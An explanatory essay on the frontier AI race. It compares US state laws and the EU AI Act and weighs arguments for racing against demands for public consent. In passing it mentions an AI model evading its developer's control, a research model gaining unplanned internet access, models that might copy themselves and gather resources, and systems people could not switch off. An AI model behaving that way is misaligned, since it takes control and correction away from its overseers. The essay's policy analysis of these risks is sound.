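# Whether to accept the AI race as settled or to require public permission and oversight

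## The AI race and who decides about it today

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Meta and the maker of Elon Musk's Grok models also compete. Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Companies like these, which train some of the most capable models in existence, are usually called frontier developers.

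The US government wants its companies to win the AI race. "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning," said an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, in September 2026. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) takes the remark as evidence that the administration sees acceleration as the only way forward. The Chinese government's public line is more cautious, though Chinese companies are still building AI. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, in the Chinese government's account of the November 2026 talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, both countries would keep AI "always under human control".

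### What the companies are trying to build

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before any of these companies existed. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

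Good was in favour of building the machine, although this statement sounds like a warning. The paper begins, in the excerpts at organism.earth, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

The usual term is now superintelligence rather than Good's word, and it means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The loop in the argument is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and trains its own successors, each better at doing the same, with little or no human work in between. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term and the idea of a "seed AI" that starts the process.

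Superintelligence is a level of ability, and RSI is a way of making AI, so either could arrive without the other. Human researchers might do all the work that leads to superintelligence. Or AI might take over the research but stall before reaching superintelligence, because each further gain is harder to find than the last.

The companies talk openly about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued there that each version of Claude, Anthropic's model, might soon build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI had written in December 2025 that RSI could be dangerous if researchers did not share what they knew about it. But Anthropic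 also wrote that RSI "is not inevitable" and that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause work at the frontier, Scientific American reported.

Because Anthropic's description includes the word "fully", it would exclude a project in which one engineer still approved every training run, even if AI did everything else. Scientific American's paraphrase, successors built "with little human input", would include that project. Salvaggio doubts that AI will soon build its own successors by either definition. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but computers can check code automatically, and Salvaggio argues that skill at such tasks does not necessarily carry over to choosing research questions or noticing that an approach has failed.

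### Who decides inside the companies

A company's executives decide when a training run starts, and its board can overrule them. The main internal constraint is a safety framework, a document in which the company sets its own thresholds (capability levels that trigger extra safeguards) and explains how it will test for them. The large developers wrote these frameworks before any law required them and can also revise them.

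Companies' own safety checks sometimes work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before the model is released, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). But OpenAI itself decided whether to stop and when to resume.

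Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through their own holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. That control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, according to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's dual-class share structure. Someone who bought Anthropic stock when it went public in November therefore has almost no way to stop a training run. The trustees, whom the public does not elect, have more power because they could elect directors who would block one.

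In its filing for the listing, Anthropic did at least warn investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Kornbluh (2026) highlights this line in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.

The companies are also trying to regulate themselves jointly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they will fund, to coordinate incident reports and pre-release testing. They modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers police themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that no comparable agency oversees the new body.

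### What the laws require

Congress has left regulation of frontier models to the states, and three have passed laws: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it starts developing a model, though two of them seem to at first. The European Union's AI Act doesn't require permission at that stage either.

The state laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and impose heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious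 crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that effectively includes every major developer in the world.

The comparison below uses AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for the text of the California law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for Illinois.

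| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Statement on file before developing | No | Yes | Yes |
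| State approval before developing | No | No | No |

California's law was deliberately mild. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and is much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

New York's law has a clause that works as registration, though it reads like a licence. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) also uses the word "registration" for the process that the state has now opened. Under the clause, which Illinois copied, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. It contains nothing about what the company plans to train or how dangerous that might be,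 and the law gives the office that receives it no power to turn a company down. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the company's unpaid share of the office's costs. The daily fines would total $365,000 over a year, for a company with revenue of at least $500 million.

Illinois added an audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reporting to outside verification. Auditors and developers cannot have a financial interest in each other. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also gives auditors access to unredacted documents. However, auditors check whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, and the company writes the framework. If that framework allowed AI to take over the company's research, an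 auditor could report full compliance while this was happening.

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish a report on a model it uses only in-house, which is where RSI would begin. The developer must publish one when it deploys a new model, and "deploy" means making it available to a third party. If a company kept its best model in-house and used it to develop the next one, its framework would have to cover the risks of internal use, and it would have to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The state would keep that summary confidential, and the public would learn nothing about that particular model until the company released it, if it ever did.

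The European Union learns of a model earlier and can do more about it. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the AI Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). Notice can be due before training starts because, as the Act's preamble notes, companies reserve computing power for large runs in advance (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing, require safety measures, fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, and have it restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, 2026).

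The European Commission has real oversight because it can inspect an AI project from outside, demand changes and stop it, though it can stop it only in the European market. A provider that notifies the Commission does not have to wait for an answer before training its model. The Commission also prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its AI Office may be too small, too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

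In the United States, the executive branch makes decisions about AI case by case. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves that is "morally binding" by its own terms. Federal testing of models is also voluntary, and Kornbluh puts the testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The government can also impose restrictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order limited who could use those models but left the company free to train the next ones. Austin reports that Trump warned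 the companies of the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. Neither proposal is law.

### Informed, consulted, represented, able to refuse

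Saying that the public should be "involved" in these decisions can mean any of four things. People are informed when they learn what a company is doing. They are consulted when someone asks for their view before deciding, with no duty to follow it. They are represented when someone who answers to them takes part in the decision. They are able to refuse when the project cannot go ahead without their agreement or that of a body entitled to speak for them.

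Having one of these does not guarantee the others. Anthropic informs its new shareholders of the danger, but they can do almost nothing about it.

The state laws mostly require companies to disclose information, but companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. There is little consultation. Members of the public can report an incident to a state office or complain to the EU's AI Office, but only after the decision to build has been made. Representation is also limited. Voters chose the legislators who passed these laws, but the laws give no elected official a part in the decision to train a model. The European Commission comes closest to having a power of refusal, but it can only refuse a product that already exists.

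Consent is agreement by people who are informed and able to refuse. Consultation is not a substitute, even when it is done well. Axios reports that Anthropic plans to engage lawmakers on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which is consultation unless the lawmakers can stop the project. Anthropic's wish for "the world" to have the option of a pause is harder to classify, because the phrase doesn't specify who would have that option.

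People draw three conclusions from this. Some think the race is settled because somebody will build advanced AI soon whatever any one company, country or public decides, so the right side needs to get there first. Others think nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of the people who would live with the result. A third group would let building continue, provided that a public body can inspect the work, demand changes and stop it.

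## The case that the race is settled and should be won

The claim that somebody will soon build advanced AI regardless is a forecast, and a person could accept it while dreading the result. Arguing that "we should do it first" requires a further reason. Supporters of the race have offered several, not all of which are consistent with each other.

### If one developer stops, another takes over

When a company stops training frontier models, its customers, investors and researchers can move to a competitor, which builds the same technology a little later. If the company that stopped was the more careful one, the technology then comes from a less careful company. So a careful company should stay in the race.

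The same reasoning applies to countries. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists it among many ways a pause could backfire. AI development might "shift towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". Or, if the pause exempted national security, development might move from civilian companies to the military, where outsiders would see less of it.

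Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written at length about how badly AI could go. Yet in *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom reads Amodei as insisting, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, that pushing AI capabilities forward is the only option. In September 2026 Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). These positions are compatible, because a chief executive can want every company to slow down and still see no point in slowing down alone.

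The replacement argument works only if the replacement arrives quickly and is no more careful than the company that left. It also assumes that staying in the race doesn't speed up the other companies, but it may well do so. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) give the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. If DeepSeek was following OpenAI, it would have taken longer to fill the gap had OpenAI held back. But DeepSeek may already have been well on its way, since four months is a short time.

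A company can slow down somewhat even with a ruthless competitor close behind. Bostrom points out that a developer with a lead can use it to take extra precautions and still finish first. A company three months ahead, for example, could pause for two. Bostrom puts the current lead at a small number of months and finds it unclear who holds it. That leaves little time for a pause, but the replacement argument gives no reason to refuse one that is shorter than the lead.

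The argument is also mostly a prediction that one company's withdrawal would achieve little. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show that the company is right to build. A dealer in stolen phones could truthfully say that other dealers would take the business. The argument also applies only to a company that stops alone. A law that bound every American company would leave only foreign companies to take their place, so the case against such a law has to rest on foreign competition.

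### Staying ahead of China

American politicians see China as the foreign country that would take America's place. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan's reason is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain the most economically and militarily. The plan calls for removing barriers to innovation, and President Trump had already rescinded President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information.

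Arbel and Tokson, who reject the argument, have collected statements of it from both parties. Vice President Vance worried that an American pause for safety could leave the country "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than impose European-style rules. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Schumer's warning is compatible with strict safety rules as long as they let the United States keep its lead, though Cruz's statement is harder to reconcile with such rules.

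Trump restated the position several times in the autumn of 2026. When asked on September 13 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", AsiaOne reports. He said that some guardrails were possible and that winning would itself help deal with the risks. The same weekend, House Speaker Mike Johnson asked for "some guardrails" but called the loss of the American edge a national security threat.

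Nine days later Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology, and he rejected global control of it (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). The new name became official on September 29, when he signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). The change makes official statements harder to interpret, because "super intelligence" in US government documents now covers all AI, including a customer-service chatbot. A promise to win the super intelligence race may not be a promise to build machines that outperform people at everything.

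The administration argues that if either the United States or China is going to hold the most powerful technology in the world, people who would rather live under American influence than Chinese have a reason to want the United States to get it first, even at some risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar judgment when he ordered AI into a range of military systems, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's aims match those of the people in charge of it.

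Hegseth's comparison could be correct for a targeting system that makes occasional errors and wrong for a superintelligence. Whose AI is best matters a great deal if the danger is a hostile government using AI it can control. But if nobody can control the AI, an American system is about as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one, and hurrying to build it increases the danger.

The case for winning the race also requires that being first bring a lasting advantage, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would. They argue that AI, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line, and that labs quickly copy each other's discoveries. Anthropic has documented what it calls industrial-scale campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, involving over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If rivals learn from the leader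 in this way, faster progress by the leader also speeds up theirs.

Some technological leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades, and the makers of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, have kept theirs. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to factories, capital and know-how that are harder to copy than an algorithm. But frontier AI runs on those chips, so part of an American lead might last too. Arbel and Tokson largely accept this and want policymakers to work on chips, data centers and power generation, none of which requires a government to give up safety rules.

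Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the best reason to think that a short lead could become permanent. If AI that improves AI makes each round of progress faster, a company a few months ahead might pull away until nobody could catch it. Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually show diminishing returns, that chips and electricity would limit the process, and that a competitor would start catching up as soon as its own systems began improving themselves. Nobody has run this process to its end, so both sides are forecasting. RSI is also awkward for the administration, because being first matters most in the version of the race where people would do the least of the work and have the least time to notice a mistake.

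The rivalry argument, unlike the replacement argument, is about what should happen. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race is settled, because if American policy can determine whether the United States wins, the outcome is still undecided. A government with that much influence might also use it to seek a slower pace on both sides, though China might not agree or keep its word.

### What waiting costs

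Bostrom's main argument is about the deaths superintelligence could prevent, not about China. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but a patient who goes without it will soon die of the disease.

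The calculation behind this is short. Suppose a person expects to live L₀ more years without superintelligence and L₁ more years with it. Suppose also that launching it kills everyone at once with probability p and otherwise succeeds. The launch then gives the person (1 − p) × L₁ years on average, which is more than L₀ whenever

p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy minus the age of the median person. For L₁, Bostrom supposes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. On these numbers, a person who cared only about living longer should accept a 95% chance that everyone dies.

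Nearly all of that comes from the 1,400 figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, making L₁ equal to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. That is still far more danger than most people would accept from a new technology, but the difference shows how much the answer depends on a guess about ageing. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on Bostrom's website calls it "clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. The version posted to a discussion forum says only "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

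The formula ignores how good the years are, so Bostrom also weights them by quality. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, the acceptable risk would rise from 33% to 67%. Under the same weighting, if people survived but lived half as well, perhaps under systems they could not switch off, 60 such years would be worth less than 40 ordinary ones and no risk would be worth taking.

It also treats everyone as the average person. Suppose again that success adds 20 years for everybody. Someone with 8 years left would break even at a 71% risk of death, and someone with 60 years left at 25%. Everyone shares the same launch, so a 50% risk would be a good bet for the first person and a bad one for the second. Bostrom accepts that interests diverge and argues that giving priority to the old, sick and poor favours an earlier date. That holds only if they would receive the treatments. The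 paper does not cover how the benefits would be divided between countries, or between a developer and everyone else.

The simple formula compares launching now with never launching, but a third option is to wait while researchers try to make the system safer. In a fuller model, Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying at the usual rate, and calculates the best delay. The first figure in each cell below counts all future years equally, and the second discounts them by 3% a year, as many economists would.

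| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait / no wait | no wait / 29.1 years | 14.3 / 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a person who put the present risk at 50% and expected it to fall by a tenth each year should want to wait about nine years. Under the formula in the paper's appendix, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point another year of safety work would remove about two percentage points of risk, and the deaths of people who could not wait would cancel the gain. Someone who thinks a one-in-five chance of killing everybody is obviously unacceptable will not find the model persuasive, however carefully they choose the inputs.

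One reason to think it unacceptable is that extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Bostrom explicitly leaves these people out. Earlier work that counted humanity's future gave much lower figures. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who valued their own survival would accept more. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends leaving future people out, calling extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and says people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Haggstrom expects that most would turn down even a 1% risk. Neither offers evidence about what people would choose, and both discuss a bet that each person could refuse, whereas individuals could not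 refuse the risk from a launch.

The harm of delay justifies racing only if superintelligence would deliver the cures and narrower AI could not. Bostrom concedes that an anti-ageing breakthrough from less powerful AI could make a much longer wait worthwhile. He also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a developer whose rival is a few months behind cannot pause alone for two years, so the plan requires someone to be able to stop the race when competition is fiercest.

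Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, as an argument that "we should go for it". Bostrom is more guarded, writing that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The delay argument also conflicts with the replacement argument. If other developers would build superintelligence almost as soon anyway, one country's withdrawal would barely delay the cures, and the 170,000 deaths a day are no reason for that country to hurry. If withdrawal would delay the cures by years, then the country's decision matters and the race is not settled. A supporter therefore can't rely fully on both arguments. The delay argument is also only about what should happen. It gives no reason to expect that anyone will build superintelligence, or that the first to do so will make it safe.

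In an October 2026 interview with Politico, Altman proposed a looser version of the same trade, saying that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). He was answering a question about how OpenAI's approach to safety differs from Anthropic's, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the benefits he had in mind included wide public access to AI.

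*Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Altman also rejected catastrophic risks and loss of control in the same exchange, so he was not endorsing Bostrom's gamble. His position is closer to how societies treat cars, which kill many people every year but which few want to ban. The comparison works if someone can tell in advance which harms will stay small. At present, developers mostly draw the line between bad things and catastrophes themselves. A month before the exchange, Altman had told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", which does not suggest that this line is easy to draw.

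### Elections and prior permission

Americans elected a president who openly supports the AI race, which answers the criticism that nobody asked the public. Trump rescinded Biden's reporting rules within days of taking office, and his administration's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race". If a company or a group of worried scientists tried to stop what an elected government wanted, they would be substituting their own judgement for the voters'.

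Altman made a similar argument in March 2026, during the dispute between AI companies and the Pentagon over military uses of their models. He said AI companies should trust the democratic process because, for all its "deep flaws", it "is better than all other systems", according to AlterNet's *'Opportunistic and sloppy'*. He argued that abandoning the process whenever some people dislike whoever is in charge would be bad for society. OpenAI had just made its own deal with the Pentagon, so Altman had an interest in this conclusion. He was discussing who decides how the government uses AI, but the principle extends naturally to who decides whether to build it.

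The other half of the mandate argument comes from how societies have usually treated inventions. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the best-known defence of this approach, the American technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, with regulators dealing with problems as they appear, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Thierer thinks that making inventors prove safety first would prevent many good things, because somebody can always imagine a way for them to go wrong. The favourite example is the commercial internet. Nobody applied for a licence to start a search engine, and a licensing board in 1995 would have had little idea what to ask applicants.

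Most software has developed this way, but new medicines and nuclear power stations have not, so supporters of the race have to explain why superintelligence should be treated like a search engine. Thierer's exception for technologies with a compelling case for serious harm makes this harder. People can deal with problems as they appear only if they are still able to act, and a system that escaped its developers' control might take that ability away. Whether anyone has made a compelling case for serious harm is disputed, but it is difficult to dismiss the case as a critic's fantasy when Amodei, Altman and Musk have all called for slower development. Trump attributed such warnings to unnamed "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen".

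The claim about elections holds only if voters decided something about superintelligence, and choosing a president who favours AI in general is weak evidence that they did. Congress has passed no law authorising any company to build it, and leaving something unregulated is not the same as approving it. An American election also gives no mandate from people in other countries, who would share the danger but had no vote. China's leaders cannot use the argument at all, because they do not face competitive elections.

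An electoral mandate can show that a company is entitled to build for now, but not that building is wise. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the outcome is beyond anyone's control, because voters can change their minds. If Congress passed the ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) that Casar and Sanders have proposed, the ban would have the same democratic authority that supporters now claim for the race, and Altman's principle would oblige the companies to obey it.

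## The case that nobody may build superintelligence without consent

Elected governments take many risks on their citizens' behalf. Some opponents of the AI race argue that no election has settled this one, and that companies are exposing everyone alive to a chance of death without asking them. Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developers themselves say that their work carries a chance of catastrophe.
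2. That chance falls on everyone, including people who gain nothing from the work.
3. Nobody may impose a grave risk on others without either their consent or a justification they could accept.
4. The developers have neither.
5. So nobody may build superintelligence until they do.

Few defenders of this view spell out every step of the argument. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) comes closest. It begins with a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge that has started to lift and asks the family in the back whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, and the family says no. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives were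 at stake and nobody knew the odds. Unlike Altman, the driver had also asked the people whose lives were at risk.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. That is only weak evidence against the paper's argument, because a driver who takes a 1% risk of crashing also avoids a crash 99 times in 100.

### What the developers say about the danger

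Häggström reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and that Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* adds that Elon Musk puts the risk at 20% and that Demis Hassabis, long the head of Google DeepMind, calls it "definitely non-zero". Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, says the leaders of the top companies privately expect utopia with 80% probability and human extinction with 20%. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* quotes his objection that six people are "determining the future for eight billion people without their consent".

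These figures are guesses, and Harris doesn't name the people behind the 20%. A sceptic might also call them advertising, since saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Whether the developers are acting wrongly depends partly on what they believe. A driver who thinks the brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing shouldn't drive past a school, even if a mechanic later finds nothing wrong with them. What a regulator should do depends more on the actual risk, and a chief executive's guess is much weaker evidence of that.

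Häggström finds one precedent for knowingly risking everyone's lives, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead. In 2023, OpenAI wrote in its technical report on GPT-4 that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". It released the model anyway. Both decisions turned out safely, but Häggström objects that the people who made them did not know they would.

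### Whose permission is missing

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal reach a similar conclusion without relying on the risk of extinction. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or beats the median person at every cognitive task, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. They argue that AGI would change politics and the economy so much that a democracy should decide whether it wants such a system at all before discussing safety rules. They call this a "democratic greenlight".

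They argue that even AGI that did what people asked could end democracy. If it governed better than people do, voters would be tempted to let it run agencies, then choose which problems to work on, and eventually set society's priorities. The argument is therefore relevant even to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible. It is also more speculative in one respect, because it depends on how voters would respond to a machine that does not yet exist.

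Some companies ask for the public's views, but Lazar and Pascal argue that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because the company still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. A company's board cannot stand in for the public either. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were in other people's position, he would wonder why OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig points out that OpenAI never did this, and calls the companies' conduct tyranny. "Tyranny" is too strong a word for companies that a legislature could stop with an ordinary law, but Altman's plan shows that a developer accepted that outsiders had a claim to be represented.

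### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

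The signatories have little else in common. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. More than 133,000 people had signed by April 2026, according to *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026).

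They also gave different reasons for signing, which the institute collected in a press release. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, complained that the developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

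Russell's description fits the condition about scientists better than the one about the public. A pure safety rule would let a company go ahead once it proved its machine safe, but under the statement the public could still refuse, perhaps because people did not want machines doing all the work. The statement leaves open how to measure "strong public buy-in", so a government might point to a favourable poll when a signatory had expected a referendum.

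### When people may put others at risk

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of serious harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Everyone imposes some risk on others. A person driving to work might kill a cyclist, but nobody thinks the driver must first get permission from every cyclist in town. A rule against imposing any risk without consent would be absurd, so the argument depends on some way to tell grave risks from ordinary ones.

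One trip by car adds very little to anyone's danger. Most of the people it endangers also travel by road or buy goods that came by road. The law requires drivers to have licences and insurance, and if road deaths rise, people will still be alive to change the rules.

Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, offers a more exact test. Roughly, an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so the mild discomfort of ten million people can't outweigh one person's death. Nobody can reasonably reject a rule if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

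Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains the disagreement with an example about air travel. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be hurt.

Ex ante contractualism considers people's complaints before anything has happened. Each resident can complain only of a one-in-a-million chance of injury. Passengers would lose more than that if flying stopped, so flying may continue. Because somebody will almost certainly be injured, ex post contractualism gives that person's complaint full weight, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. Losing an arm is worse than losing a holiday, so flying must stop unless the victims receive enough compensation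 to make up most of the difference.

Endörfer thinks the ex ante view handles compensation badly. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for a lost arm, and each resident has a one-in-a-million chance of losing one. Before any accident, a promise to pay each victim that sum is worth 50 cents to each resident. On the ex ante view, an airline could therefore pay every resident 50 cents and owe nothing more to a farmer who later lost an arm. Endörfer calls this callous and argues that the ex post view avoids it without requiring a ban on air travel.

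Endörfer writes about routine activities that injure a few people out of many. A 10% chance of extinction is different, because either everyone dies or nobody does. If eight billion people each faced a separate 10% risk of death, about 800 million of them would almost certainly die, and an ex post contractualist would count those deaths in full. If they all shared a single 10% risk, most likely nobody would die. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if it is nearly certain to strike at least one person. A 10% risk of extinction doesn't meet that condition, so even an ex post contractualist might discount the harm by its probability.

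Extinction would still be a heavy burden after discounting it by its probability. At a 10% risk, a 20-year-old who expects to live another 60 years loses six of those years on average. Compensation can't reduce the burden, since extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it.

But a patient with a year to live may have a stronger complaint than the 20-year-old. A successful superintelligence would give the patient another 20 years, and a ban would deprive the patient of a 90% chance of those years, or 18 years on average. Contractualists compare the two people's complaints one against one, and on these numbers the patient has more to lose. Supporters of a ban have to show that the patient could get a cure some other way, or that the cure is much less certain than this example assumes.

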